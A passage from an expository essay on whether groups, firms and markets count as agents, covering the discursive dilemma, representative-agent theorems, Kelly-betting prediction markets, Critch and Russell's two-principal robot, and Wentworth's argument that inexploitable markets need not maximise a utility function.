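- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets these conditions can always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if they include each proposition or its negation, consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include whatever follows from them.

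The three judges are enough to show why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". By anonymity, only the number of supporters can matter. By systematicity, the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. The court therefore has to accept all three or none, and the rule fails in both cases. If the court accepts all three, p and q together imply "p and q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, but it has not accepted p.

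The proof extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the three still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "p and q" and half its negation, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

The theorem shows that any such rule fails for some combination of judgments, but not how often those combinations arise. In a companion paper also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compared the theorem with two established results on combining preferences. The committee had this problem with its paintings, and economists face it when they ask whether a market has one set of preferences.

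### Ways round the theorem

Real groups manage by giving up one of the requirements. Some give up universal domain and rely on a pattern in their members' views. The members can be placed in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments are that person's and are consistent. The three judges cannot be arranged this way, because judge 3 would have to stand between the others for p and for q, but at one end for the conjunction "p and q".

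Other groups give up anonymity. In many corporate bodies, directors have the authority to keep the body's judgments coherent, though shareholders can revolt. A group can also give up completeness by endorsing only propositions with very broad support. When a group judges three propositions and their negations, requiring a majority of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. In the contract case, however, all three judges would have to agree, and they agree on none of the propositions, so the court would reach no verdict.

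The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The court accepts p and accepts q because a majority accepts each, but it accepts "p and q" because that conclusion follows from them, regardless of how many judges accept it. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, as p and q are.

The premise-based procedure can also produce a collective judgment that no member shares. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a workplace safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee doubts that the device would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each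 premise has a two-to-one majority, so the company makes it.

For the same reason, knowing how the members judge a question does not always tell us how the group will judge it. In a second court that follows the same procedure, two judges might reject both p and q while the third accepts both. As in the first court, two judges oppose liability and one supports it. But now majorities reject p and q, so this court finds the defendant not liable, whereas the first court found the defendant liable. List concludes that a group's judgment on a question can depend entirely on its members' opinions, but not only on their opinions about that question.

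Someone still has to decide which questions are the premises. The employees could instead start from their unanimous opposition to the sacrifice and conclude that the danger can't be serious. List and Pettit accept that people often disagree about where to start and that no propositions stand out as the natural premises. A chair who chooses the order of questions may therefore also determine the outcome.

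### What the dilemma shows about agency

Any three people can produce the dilemma. A polling company could ask three strangers about p, q and "p and q" and find majorities for the first two and against the third. Nobody would conclude that the strangers form an agent. If anything, the inconsistency counts against agency, since a group with contradictory judgments has no clear basis for acting.

The premise-based procedure does not create an agent by itself either. A clerk could apply it to the strangers' answers and get a consistent set of judgments that nobody acts on. For a collective judgment to work as a belief, it has to affect what the group does next. The company's judgment that the danger is serious works as a belief if the company buys the safety device and, a year later, treats the danger as serious when choosing its insurance, but not if the employees hold the vote and then quietly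 take the pay rise.

The dilemma refutes the idea that a group's judgment is always shorthand for what most members think about the same question. It also shows that a group can't rely on its members' votes alone to keep its judgments consistent. But it doesn't show that the group has goals and acts on its judgments to pursue them, which would take other evidence.

### The view that only members act

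Fourie describes two philosophers who think that no such evidence could be enough. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948, during the debate over German guilt for the war, that respect for individual dignity requires us to recognise that only individuals act and answer for their actions. In 1983 Manuel Velasquez applied a similar view to companies, arguing that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that it carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. Twenty years later he added that a person's beliefs and purposes literally exist in a conscious mind, while a company has only "as if" intentions, by analogy or because the law treats it as having them.

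Velasquez can grant that the employees' company bought a device that no employee thought worth buying. His argument still applies, because employees chose the procedure, counted the votes and placed the order. List agrees that a group can't act unless some of its members do, but replies that this does not make the group's action theirs. An employee who only voted on the premises of the decision may have opposed the purchase, so it is hard to say that he intended it.

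This disagreement depends on whether having a belief requires a conscious mind. If it does, companies have no beliefs, and neither do most robots. List's conditions require only a state that encodes how things are and guides action. Under the broad definition of an agent, Velasquez's "as if" intentions would be enough to make a company an agent, if they explain what it does. His distinction between real and "as if" intentions matters more for blame than for agency.

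List supports the argument about blame with the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List argues that if only individuals can be responsible, some responsibility is left unassigned. This is a reason for the law to punish companies, but it is weak evidence that the ferry company was an agent. Its procedures failed because people at every level were careless, and being careless is hardly pursuing a goal.

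In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling raised an objection that does not depend on consciousness. They described a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts between workers, managers, lenders, suppliers and customers. On this view, a firm's behaviour, like a market's, is the equilibrium of many people's separate aims. Jensen and Meckling observed that people seldom mistake the wheat market for an individual but often make that mistake with organisations.

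Suppose a bakery chain keeps opening shops that lose money. An observer who thinks the chain wants profit will be puzzled. Someone who reads the contracts may find that the manager's bonus depends on total sales, the bank's loan is secured on the shops, and the owners see the accounts only once a year. We can use these facts to explain the openings without attributing any goal to the chain.

This account directly threatens List's argument, which relies on the claim that social science can't explain firms without treating them as agents. It can also accommodate the discursive dilemma. A contract theorist would say that the employees agreed in advance to be bound by the premise-based procedure, as people agree to be bound by an arbitrator, and that the purchase followed from that agreement. The dilemma shows that adding up the members' opinions on one question is not enough to explain the firm's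 decision, but it does not show that a fuller description of the members and their agreements would fail too.

However, the contract theorist has to know those agreements in detail, while a rival guessing the firm's next price usually does not. Which approach predicts more depends on how consistently real firms pursue profit, and field studies can test that.

### Firms, bureaucracies, colonies and markets

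Firms meet List's three conditions most clearly, as long as their stated beliefs and goals have separate effects on what they do. Suppose the bakery chain adopts a forecast that rye bread will outsell wheat, and orders rye flour. If a new forecast favours wheat, the chain should order wheat flour instead, even though its goal is the same. If the owners turn the chain into a charity for poor districts, the same forecast should lead it to open shops in different places. If managers ignore the forecast and act out of habit, the forecast is not a belief of the firm.

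List and Pettit include bureaucratic committees with specific briefs among the groups that need to form connected judgments. A licensing office has a register of permit holders, a purpose set by law, and officials who issue and withdraw permits, so it meets the three conditions in a simple form. An external purpose does not disqualify it, since a robot's purpose is external too. But in a large bureaucracy, individual departments may meet the conditions when the whole does not. If one department approves the widening of a road while another protects the trees beside it, the government may not have to reconcile the two decisions until work begins. Until then, the two departments look more like two agents than one.

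The ant colony also acts, and its scent trails encode something about where food is. A separate state that encodes what the colony wants is harder to find. Under the simple trail rule, the same scent marks the path and draws ants along it, so the information can't change without the motive changing too. Experiments can check, for example, whether a well-fed colony sends fewer ants down an equally strong trail. If it does, its stock of food might be that separate state.

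A market's prices might count as representational states, since they carry the information that Hayek described. But the price of flour reflects what millers and bakers want, and no further state encodes what the market itself wants. No one acts on the market's behalf either. A company that runs a stock exchange can suspend trading, but then the agent is the company, whose board made the decision, and not the market of buyers and sellers.

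List excludes unorganised collections from his theory, such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because calling them an agent explains nothing more. He holds that cooperation is not sufficient either, so when workers strike or villagers jointly provide a public good, the agents are still the individuals. A market is more structured than a street of pedestrians, because it has prices, contracts and courts to enforce them, but its participants share less of a common purpose than strikers do. Under List's test, a market would count as an agent only if economists could not explain it without attributing goals to the whole. Some economic models treat a market as a single chooser, though theorems set limits on when this is legitimate.

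### Legal agents, living agents and AI

Fourie avoids a single verdict by classifying agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Corporations are a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency because they own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names, but their moral agency is contested. Ant colonies and markets are not legal agents because they cannot sign contracts.

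We can infer little from a system's legal agency about whether goals explain its behaviour. A shell company can own a house for thirty years without making any plans, while an unregistered smuggling ring may plan constantly. Fourie adds that List is concerned mainly with moral agency. This fits List's discussion of responsibility, but none of his three conditions concerns morality.

The cases rank quite differently under enactivism, another account that Fourie describes. Enactivists ground agency in the organisation of living things. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to have norms that come from its own conditions of survival, and to actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. An ant colony does fairly well by this standard because it raises its own workers, drives out strangers and starves if it stops foraging. A company does worse because its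 boundary depends on law and its owners can wind it up while it is thriving.

List, by contrast, holds that the same kind of agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and he describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. On this view, a firm could replace its staff with AI programs one by one and remain the same sort of agent throughout. The enactivists would disagree, and so would Velasquez unless the programs were conscious.

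List also distinguishes a company, whose beliefs depend on what its members believe, from a single AI system, whose designers only influence what it does, as parents influence a child. A group of AI programs resembles a company in this respect, because the group's judgments would depend on those of its members. List and Pettit's proof does not assume that the voters are human, so three programs voting on p, q and "p and q" can reach contradictory group judgments, just as the judges did.

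## Economic theorems on whether a market has one set of preferences

Economists often model all of a country's consumers as one imaginary consumer, called the representative agent. If one person's preferences could reproduce everything a market does, there would be a good case for calling the market a collective agent. Since the 1950s, economists have proved that this is possible only under narrow conditions. In most markets, the representative agent's preferences would have to change whenever wealth passed from one trader to another. It is easier to argue that a market has beliefs, because in some betting markets the price moves as one person's opinion would if that person learned correctly from evidence.

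### What a competitive market maximises

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved the result that best supports treating a market as a single chooser. He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, as *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains. Each trader's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption, the extra utility from having slightly more to spend. A rich trader gains little utility from another dollar and so has a large weight.

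The proof relies on each trader buying flour until the last sack adds only as much utility as she would get by spending its price on something else. Multiplying that utility by her weight converts it into money, so in equilibrium one more sack adds its price to the weighted sum, whoever gets it. Moving a sack from one trader to another therefore can't raise the sum. Larger moves can't raise it either, provided each extra sack is worth less to a trader than the one before.

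Suppose a baker and a fishmonger together own 100 sacks of flour and 100 barrels of fish. Whatever the prices, the baker spends three quarters of her wealth on flour and a quarter on fish, and the fishmonger does the reverse. Her utility could be 0.75 ln(flour) + 0.25 ln(fish), and his 0.25 ln(flour) + 0.75 ln(fish). The Negishi weights are then their shares of total wealth.

| Baker's share of each good before trade | Flour after trade (baker, fishmonger) | Fish after trade (baker, fishmonger) | Price of a sack |
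|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 75, 25 | 25, 75 | 1 barrel |
| Three quarters | 90, 10 | 50, 50 | 1.67 barrels |

An outsider who offers flour at 1.2 barrels a sack finds a buyer in the second case but not in the first. The market's total holdings and the traders' tastes are the same in both. The cases differ in the market's hidden state, meaning who owns what, which the totals don't show. Theorists disagree about whether this leaves a market open to money pumps.

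Hidden state affects the weighted sum only through the weights. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) points out that a full record of ownership needs one number for each combination of consumer and good, while the weights need one for each consumer. With 1,000 consumers and 50 goods, that is 50,000 numbers for ownership and 1,000 for the weights, so many patterns of ownership lead to the same weights.

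The result also depends on how an observer scales utility. In an example from *Yquilibrium* (2023), one trader's utility is x√y and the other's is √x·y, where x and y are amounts of two goods. Maximising a weighted sum of these utilities no longer works. If there is one unit of each good and the weights are equal, the sum is highest when one trader has everything, although trade between equals would not lead there. Taking the logarithm of each utility fixes this without changing either trader's choices.

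Climate modellers use Negishi weights to compute equilibria in models that divide the world into regions. They set the weights to match the existing distribution, so transferring money from a rich region to a poor one never raises the weighted sum of the regions' utilities, however poor the second region is. This is like ranking a nest site first in an ant colony's preferences because the colony chose it. The weighted sum describes where the market ends up, but it gives no independent reason to think that the market was aiming there.

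### When the division of wealth makes no difference

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when an economist can ignore who has the money. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, give his requirement as an equation:

D(p, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

Here p is the list of prices, yᵢ is person i's income and Dᵢ is what that person buys. The equation has to hold however income is divided, so one imagined shopper, D, with everyone's combined income must always buy what the real people buy in total.

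Gorman's answer is that, for each good, everyone's Engel curve, which shows how much a person buys at each income when prices stay the same, must be a straight line with the same slope, though some people's lines may be higher than others'. Moving a dollar between any two people, whatever their incomes, must leave total purchases unchanged, so the second person must buy exactly what the first gives up. In the flour market, the baker spends 75 cents of an extra dollar on flour and the fishmonger spends 25 cents. Each has a straight Engel curve, but moving a dollar from the fishmonger to the baker raises total spending on flour by 50 cents.

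Very few populations meet this condition. Either everyone must divide their spending in the same proportions at every income, or everyone must spend each extra dollar on the same single good.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions a less strict condition, under which people's tastes may differ if each person divides spending in the same proportions at every income and everyone's share of total income is fixed, whatever the prices. The baker and the fishmonger meet this condition if each owns the same fraction of one good as of the other. When they own equal shares, the market's total purchases match those of one person who spends half her money on flour. When the baker owns three quarters, they match those of a person who spends 62.5 per cent on flour. The market's choices are consistent in both cases, but its preferences depend on how much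 each person owns.

*Lecture 0*, a set of slides hosted by Oxford University, makes the same distinction. One can construct a representative agent when markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every risk, but the distribution of wealth can still matter.

### How little rational traders guarantee

One might hope that if every trader is consistent, the market will be nearly so. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how little the consistency of individuals guarantees. Their theorems concern excess demand, which is what traders want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Kirman lists three properties that carry over from individuals to the total:

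- Small changes in prices cause small changes in excess demand.
- The value of everything traders want equals the value of everything they own.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that no other properties carry over to total excess demand. For any function with these three properties, there is a group of ordinary consumers, at least as many as there are goods, whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above a minimum. That minimum can be as small as one likes.

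Prices have this power because they change the traders' wealth as well as the cost of goods. Suppose the baker owns all 100 sacks and the fishmonger all 100 barrels. This time each wants the two goods in fixed proportions, three sacks to a barrel for her and three barrels to a sack for him. When a sack costs one barrel, she wants 75 sacks and he wants 25, which together equal the supply. If the price doubles, she becomes richer and wants 85.7 sacks, while he wants 20. Total demand for flour has risen with its price, to 105.7 sacks. The shortage would push the price up further, and laboratory markets can test whether prices really keep moving away from the level where supply meets demand.

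The two traders' combined choices are also inconsistent. At the first price, they chose 100 sacks and 100 barrels, worth 200 barrels of fish, when they could have afforded 105.7 sacks and 88.6 barrels, worth about 194. At the second price, both combinations cost 300 barrels, and they chose the 105.7 sacks and 88.6 barrels. A single consistent shopper would never make both choices, even though each trader is consistent individually.

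Like List and Pettit's theorem about group judgments, Debreu's shows what can happen, not how often it does. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that his result still holds when all consumers have identical tastes and almost the same income, so the objection that people in real markets are more alike than the consumers in his proof does little to weaken it.

Differences between people can make a market more orderly. The economist Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls as its price rises, and equilibrium is unique and stable. Kirman considers this income distribution unrealistic. Jean-Michel Grandmont later showed that widely varying tastes can produce similar order. His consumers must stay within their budgets but need not maximise anything. Smooth, predictable market demand is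 therefore weak evidence that the market is an agent, or even that its traders choose rationally.

### What goes wrong when one chooser fits the totals

Economists can still sometimes find a single chooser, called a representative agent, whose purchases match a market's total. Kirman argues that this chooser may mislead them, and concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". One of his reasons is that policies affect people differently. He describes a model by Kupiec and Sharpe in which a rule makes investors put up more of their own money when they borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors, so the chooser who matched the market before the rule no longer matches it afterwards.

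The imagined chooser's preferences can be the opposite of everyone's in the market. The economist Michael Jerison constructed an example in which two people have fixed shares of total income and their combined purchases match those of one chooser. That chooser prefers situation A to situation B, though both people prefer B. This is possible because total purchases don't show how much better off each person is. List and Pettit's employee-owned company also went against all its members, but it had adopted a procedure and acted on the result, whereas Jerison's chooser exists only in a model.

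Kirman's last objection is that a representative agent may need strange characteristics to fit the data. Total consumption in the United States varied less than economists expected from a representative agent who planned spending around long-run income. Some of them tried to explain this by giving the agent a very long planning horizon. In 1991, Clarida obtained similar smoothness by adding up the consumption of people of different ages who each followed the standard theory. On Yudkowsky's compression test, a model of many simple savers may therefore be a better description than one agent with a very long horizon.

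### Patience and caution

Groups have a further difficulty when their members value the future differently. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume and maximise the sum of their utilities. Constantine values a benefit tomorrow at 0.5 of the same benefit today, and Patience values it at 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow:

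- Today: 10 + 10 = 20
- Tomorrow: 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5

They take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the values become 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they face the original choice again and take the 10. Alone, Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait. Their joint choice changes because distant benefits matter so little to Constantine that decisions about them mostly follow Patience's preferences.

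Jackson and Yariv proved that if members of a group differ at all in patience, any method of combining their preferences over shared consumption is inconsistent over time unless it ignores a unanimous preference or follows one member alone. In their laboratory experiments, subjects chose for other people who differed in patience. Three quarters favoured immediate benefits, and fewer than 2 per cent chose consistently over time. The theorem applies most directly to groups whose members share the results of a decision, such as households, boards and legislatures, and less directly to markets, where most consumption is private.

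Millner and Heal reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can be consistent over time if its preferences can depend on the date. Constantine and Patience could decide today to weight his utility by 0.5 and hers by 0.8 tomorrow. Tomorrow they would again compare 13 with 13.35, and they would wait as planned. To keep to their plans this way, they would have to give Patience more and more say as time passes.

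Jackson and Yariv (2018) considered a representative who sees only the average amount of each good. They proved that the representative's utility can equal the weighted average of everyone's utilities, however the goods are divided, only if everyone's utility rises in a straight line with consumption, at the same rate for all. A loaf is usually worth more to a hungry person than to one who has just eaten, and the representative can't tell from the average which of them got it. Negishi's weighted sum avoids the problem because it is calculated from each person's share.

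If everyone shares the same outcome, the restrictions are weaker, but a group's preferences can still differ in kind from its members'. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person avoids gambling with a given fraction of her money, and it is 0 if she doesn't mind risk. Suppose one partner's relative risk aversion is always 0.25 and the other's is always 0.75. If they add their utilities with equal weight, the couple's relative risk aversion is 0.5 when the shared sum is 1 unit and 0.35 when it is 16. The couple still has a utility function, but its relative risk aversion changes with the amount at stake, though each partner's does not.

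### When a price works as a belief

A betting market can combine its traders' beliefs better than most markets can combine their traders' preferences. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new bridge opens by June and nothing otherwise. Many bettors use the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run by maximising its expected logarithm. If a bettor thinks the chance is p and the price is m, she stakes the fraction (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) of her wealth on the bridge opening by June when p is above m, and the fraction (m − p) ÷ m against it when p is below m.

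Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if every bettor follows this rule, the price that balances the bets is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose the baker and the fishmonger have $100 each. She thinks the chance is 0.8 and he thinks it is 0.4, so the price is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. She stakes half her money on the bridge opening and he stakes a third of his against it. If it opens, she has $133.33 and he has $66.67, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the wealth. If their beliefs stay the same for the next such bet, its price will be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.667.

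Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer thinks the baker and the fishmonger are equally likely to be the better guide. After the bridge opens, her confidence in the baker should be 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.60 = 2/3. In general, each bettor's new share of the wealth is their old share multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the price. Each bettor's share of the wealth thus works as the market's degree of confidence in that bettor.

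This limits how much worse the market can forecast than its best bettor. Over any series of bets, the market's total surprise, in the sense of the free-energy account, exceeds that bettor's by at most ln(1 ÷ the bettor's initial share of the wealth). With 100 equally rich bettors, the limit is about 4.6, however many bets they make. The limit exists because a bettor's share of the wealth grows when they forecast better than the price, and that share can't exceed 100%.

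Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors whose beliefs never changed, over 150 bets on an event with a probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. All of the learning came from money moving to the more accurate bettors, which shows that a market can learn even when no trader does.

The theorem assumes that bettors take the price as given and do not try to learn from it. Some bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving their beliefs towards the market price. When simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed more volatile and gave more weight to recent events. No general result holds for a market without Kelly bettors. If one Kelly bettor faces others who forecast better but stake their money badly, the Kelly bettor may gain wealth and make the price less accurate.

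### Agreements between people who disagree

The same shift of weight occurs when people with different beliefs design a single agent to act for them. Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

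A robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can't produce this better result. With equal weights it always splits the cake. If Alice's weight is high enough for her to get a whole red cake, she gets a whole green one too. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for another, has to multiply each party's initial weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

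Wealth in the Kelly market changes in the same way, except that it is rescaled to keep the total constant. In both cases, each party accepts the arrangement because they expect to win, so nobody has to value accuracy for its own sake. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they settle the policy in advance. The second assumption matters because Bob would rather go back to splitting the cake once it turns out to be red. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had proposed.

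### Beliefs without fixed preferences

The movement of wealth that lets a betting market learn also changes what the market maximises. In the earlier case, the baker and the fishmonger own equal shares of the flour and fish. If they bet those shares on the bridge and it opens, the baker owns two thirds of everything. The part of total spending that goes on flour then rises from 50 to 58.3 per cent, and the price of a sack rises from one barrel to 1.4, although nobody's tastes have changed.

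One can still describe the whole arrangement as the choices of a single consistent agent. Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for one agent who is unsure whether Alice's or Bob's account is correct. But each account includes both a view of the world and a utility function, so evidence that Alice is right about the cake's colour also gives more weight to what she wants. This agent's preferences are fixed only over entire histories, including every bet and its outcome. An inheritance or a new tax that nobody had allowed for would change the weights from outside the arrangement.

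A betting price is a better candidate for a representational state in List's sense than the price of flour, because it encodes how likely an event is and responds correctly to evidence. The market itself still does not act on the price, although a builder who reads it might postpone a project. An observer who knows that the bettors follow the Kelly rule can read the market's belief from the price alone. To find out what the market prefers, she also has to know who owns what, unless the traders' tastes meet Gorman's condition.

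## Markets that cannot be exploited yet maximise no utility function

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a market is not as easy to exploit as the collector who paid three fees to get his own painting back, even though a market's preferences change when wealth changes hands. He came to the question through finance, as he explained in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of an interview podcast on AI safety. The efficient market hypothesis holds that outsiders can't reliably take money out of financial markets. Coherence theorems, results about consistent choice, seem to show that a system maximises expected utility if nobody can pump money out of it. Wentworth therefore asked which utility function the markets maximise.

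*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that markets in general have no utility function. A market can be inexploitable, that is, immune to money pumps, and still lack one because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor treats them as equally good.

### Peppers and mushrooms

Suppose a market has two traders. If p is the number of peppers a trader owns and m the number of mushrooms, Alice's utility is ln p + 0.5 ln m and Bob's is 0.5 ln p + ln m. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Now compare two totals for the whole market:

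- Total A: 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms
- Total B: 120,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms

Moving from A to B doubles the peppers and halves the mushrooms. Doubling an amount always adds 0.69 to its logarithm, and halving it subtracts 0.69. The move changes Alice's utility by 0.69 − 0.35 = +0.35 if she owns nearly everything, and Bob's by 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.35 if he does.

When Alice is the rich one and the market is at A, she will accept an outsider's offer of 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Bob has almost nothing, and the trade doesn't affect his holdings, so he has no reason to object. When Bob is the rich one and the market is at B, he will accept the opposite offer. A utility function over totals would have to rank B above A to fit Alice's choice and A above B to fit Bob's, so no such function fits both.

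Knowing the price is not enough to predict the market's choice either. When a mushroom costs 3 peppers, Alice holds 6 peppers for every mushroom she owns, and Bob holds 1.5. Two markets can both have this price, one where Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and another where Bob does, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. If an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, Alice gains 0.41 in utility from the extra peppers and loses 0.35 from giving up the mushrooms, so she accepts. Bob would gain 0.55 and lose 0.69, so he refuses.

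### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Nobody can money-pump this market. Every trade needs the consent of the people whose goods it moves, so no trade lowers anyone's utility. A series of trades therefore can't leave everyone with the goods they started with but someone poorer by a fee.

An outsider could charge Alice a fee for moving from A to B and then charge Bob a fee for moving back only if nearly all the wealth passed from Alice to Bob in between. Alice would never agree to that transfer, but a tax or an inheritance could cause it. The outsider could then collect both fees, even though neither trader would have accepted a deal that left them worse off.

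Wentworth compares the market to a committee that acts only when all its members agree. In his example, one member cares only about having pepperoni on the pizza, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both, but it will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse.

This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pizzas will switch if the other one comes with a dollar, but the committee will not if the member who loses a topping values that topping more than the dollar.

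Conversely, a committee of this kind can reproduce any system's preferences that contain no cycles, however many pairs they leave unranked. All the members agree wherever the system has a preference, and for each unranked pair at least two members disagree. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza example needs two, and a system with infinitely many options may need infinitely many. Wentworth therefore concludes that when competition or natural selection has removed a system's money pumps, the result may be a committee of utility maximizers rather than a single one.

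His argument covers only choices without risk. He conjectured that a system that cannot be exploited under uncertainty would act like a committee whose members each have a utility function and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and he called this a wide-open problem. Betting makes the problem harder because it moves wealth between traders with their consent.

A commenter pointed out that nobody had formally written down the claim about markets, in the essay or in economics, though it was not hard to show informally. Discussing the sequel, *Why Not Subagents*, the same commenter reported that a search of the economics literature and a bounty had both failed to turn up a result general enough to be useful. The pepper market is one case where the claim holds, which is enough to refute the view that every inexploitable market has a utility function over its totals. Neither this example nor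 Gorman's condition covers markets whose traders can sign contracts with one another, and the later dispute is about such contracts.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Wentworth that the example describes the outcomes wrongly. People with preferences over peppers and mushrooms may form a group whose preferences are over who gets what, rather than over the totals. "Alice gains 60,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" and "Bob gains 60,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" would then be different outcomes, and the market could consistently accept one and reject the other.

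Wentworth replied that even then the market passes up guaranteed gains. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Had they accepted both, Alice would have had two more peppers and Bob exactly what he started with. The market has not been money-pumped, since it has lost nothing by refusing.

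Soares answered that capable traders would accept both deals, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. Even a ban on such payments might not stop them. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, the amounts are reversed. If each decides only when the offer comes, whoever would lose the dollar vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain about $500,000.

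Soares accepted that a group can't work out such agreements from its members' utility functions alone, because the deal with the highest sum of utilities depends on how each member's utility function is scaled. The members also need some shared idea of a fair split.

Wentworth called this a big update to his view of highly intelligent traders, but he was unsure how far it applied to others. He gave the example of the pancreas and the thalamus, which both draw on the body's energy supply but can't be persuaded to make side payments. Soares agreed that many existing optimizers are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

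### Contracts that complete a group's preferences

Wentworth and Lorell retracted part of the earlier essay in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that a system with incomplete preferences follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would serve its preferences better. The system therefore has a reason to sign contracts or make commitments that fill in the missing preferences.

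In their example, the two authors have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza, and either can veto an offer to swap it for another. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. A utility function for the pair can't give unranked pizzas the same number. Mushroom would then equal anchovy, and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

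They can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks the pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and a utility function can represent that ranking.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that on 20 of 80 evenings they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy, and on the other 60 they hold an anchovy pizza and can swap it only for pepperoni.

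| Arrangement | Pizzas eaten | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 mushroom, 60 anchovy | 200 | 100 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 20 anchovy, 60 pepperoni | 180 | 200 |
| John gives up his veto; David gives up his with probability 1/3 | On average, 60 anchovy and 20 pepperoni | 220 | 120 |

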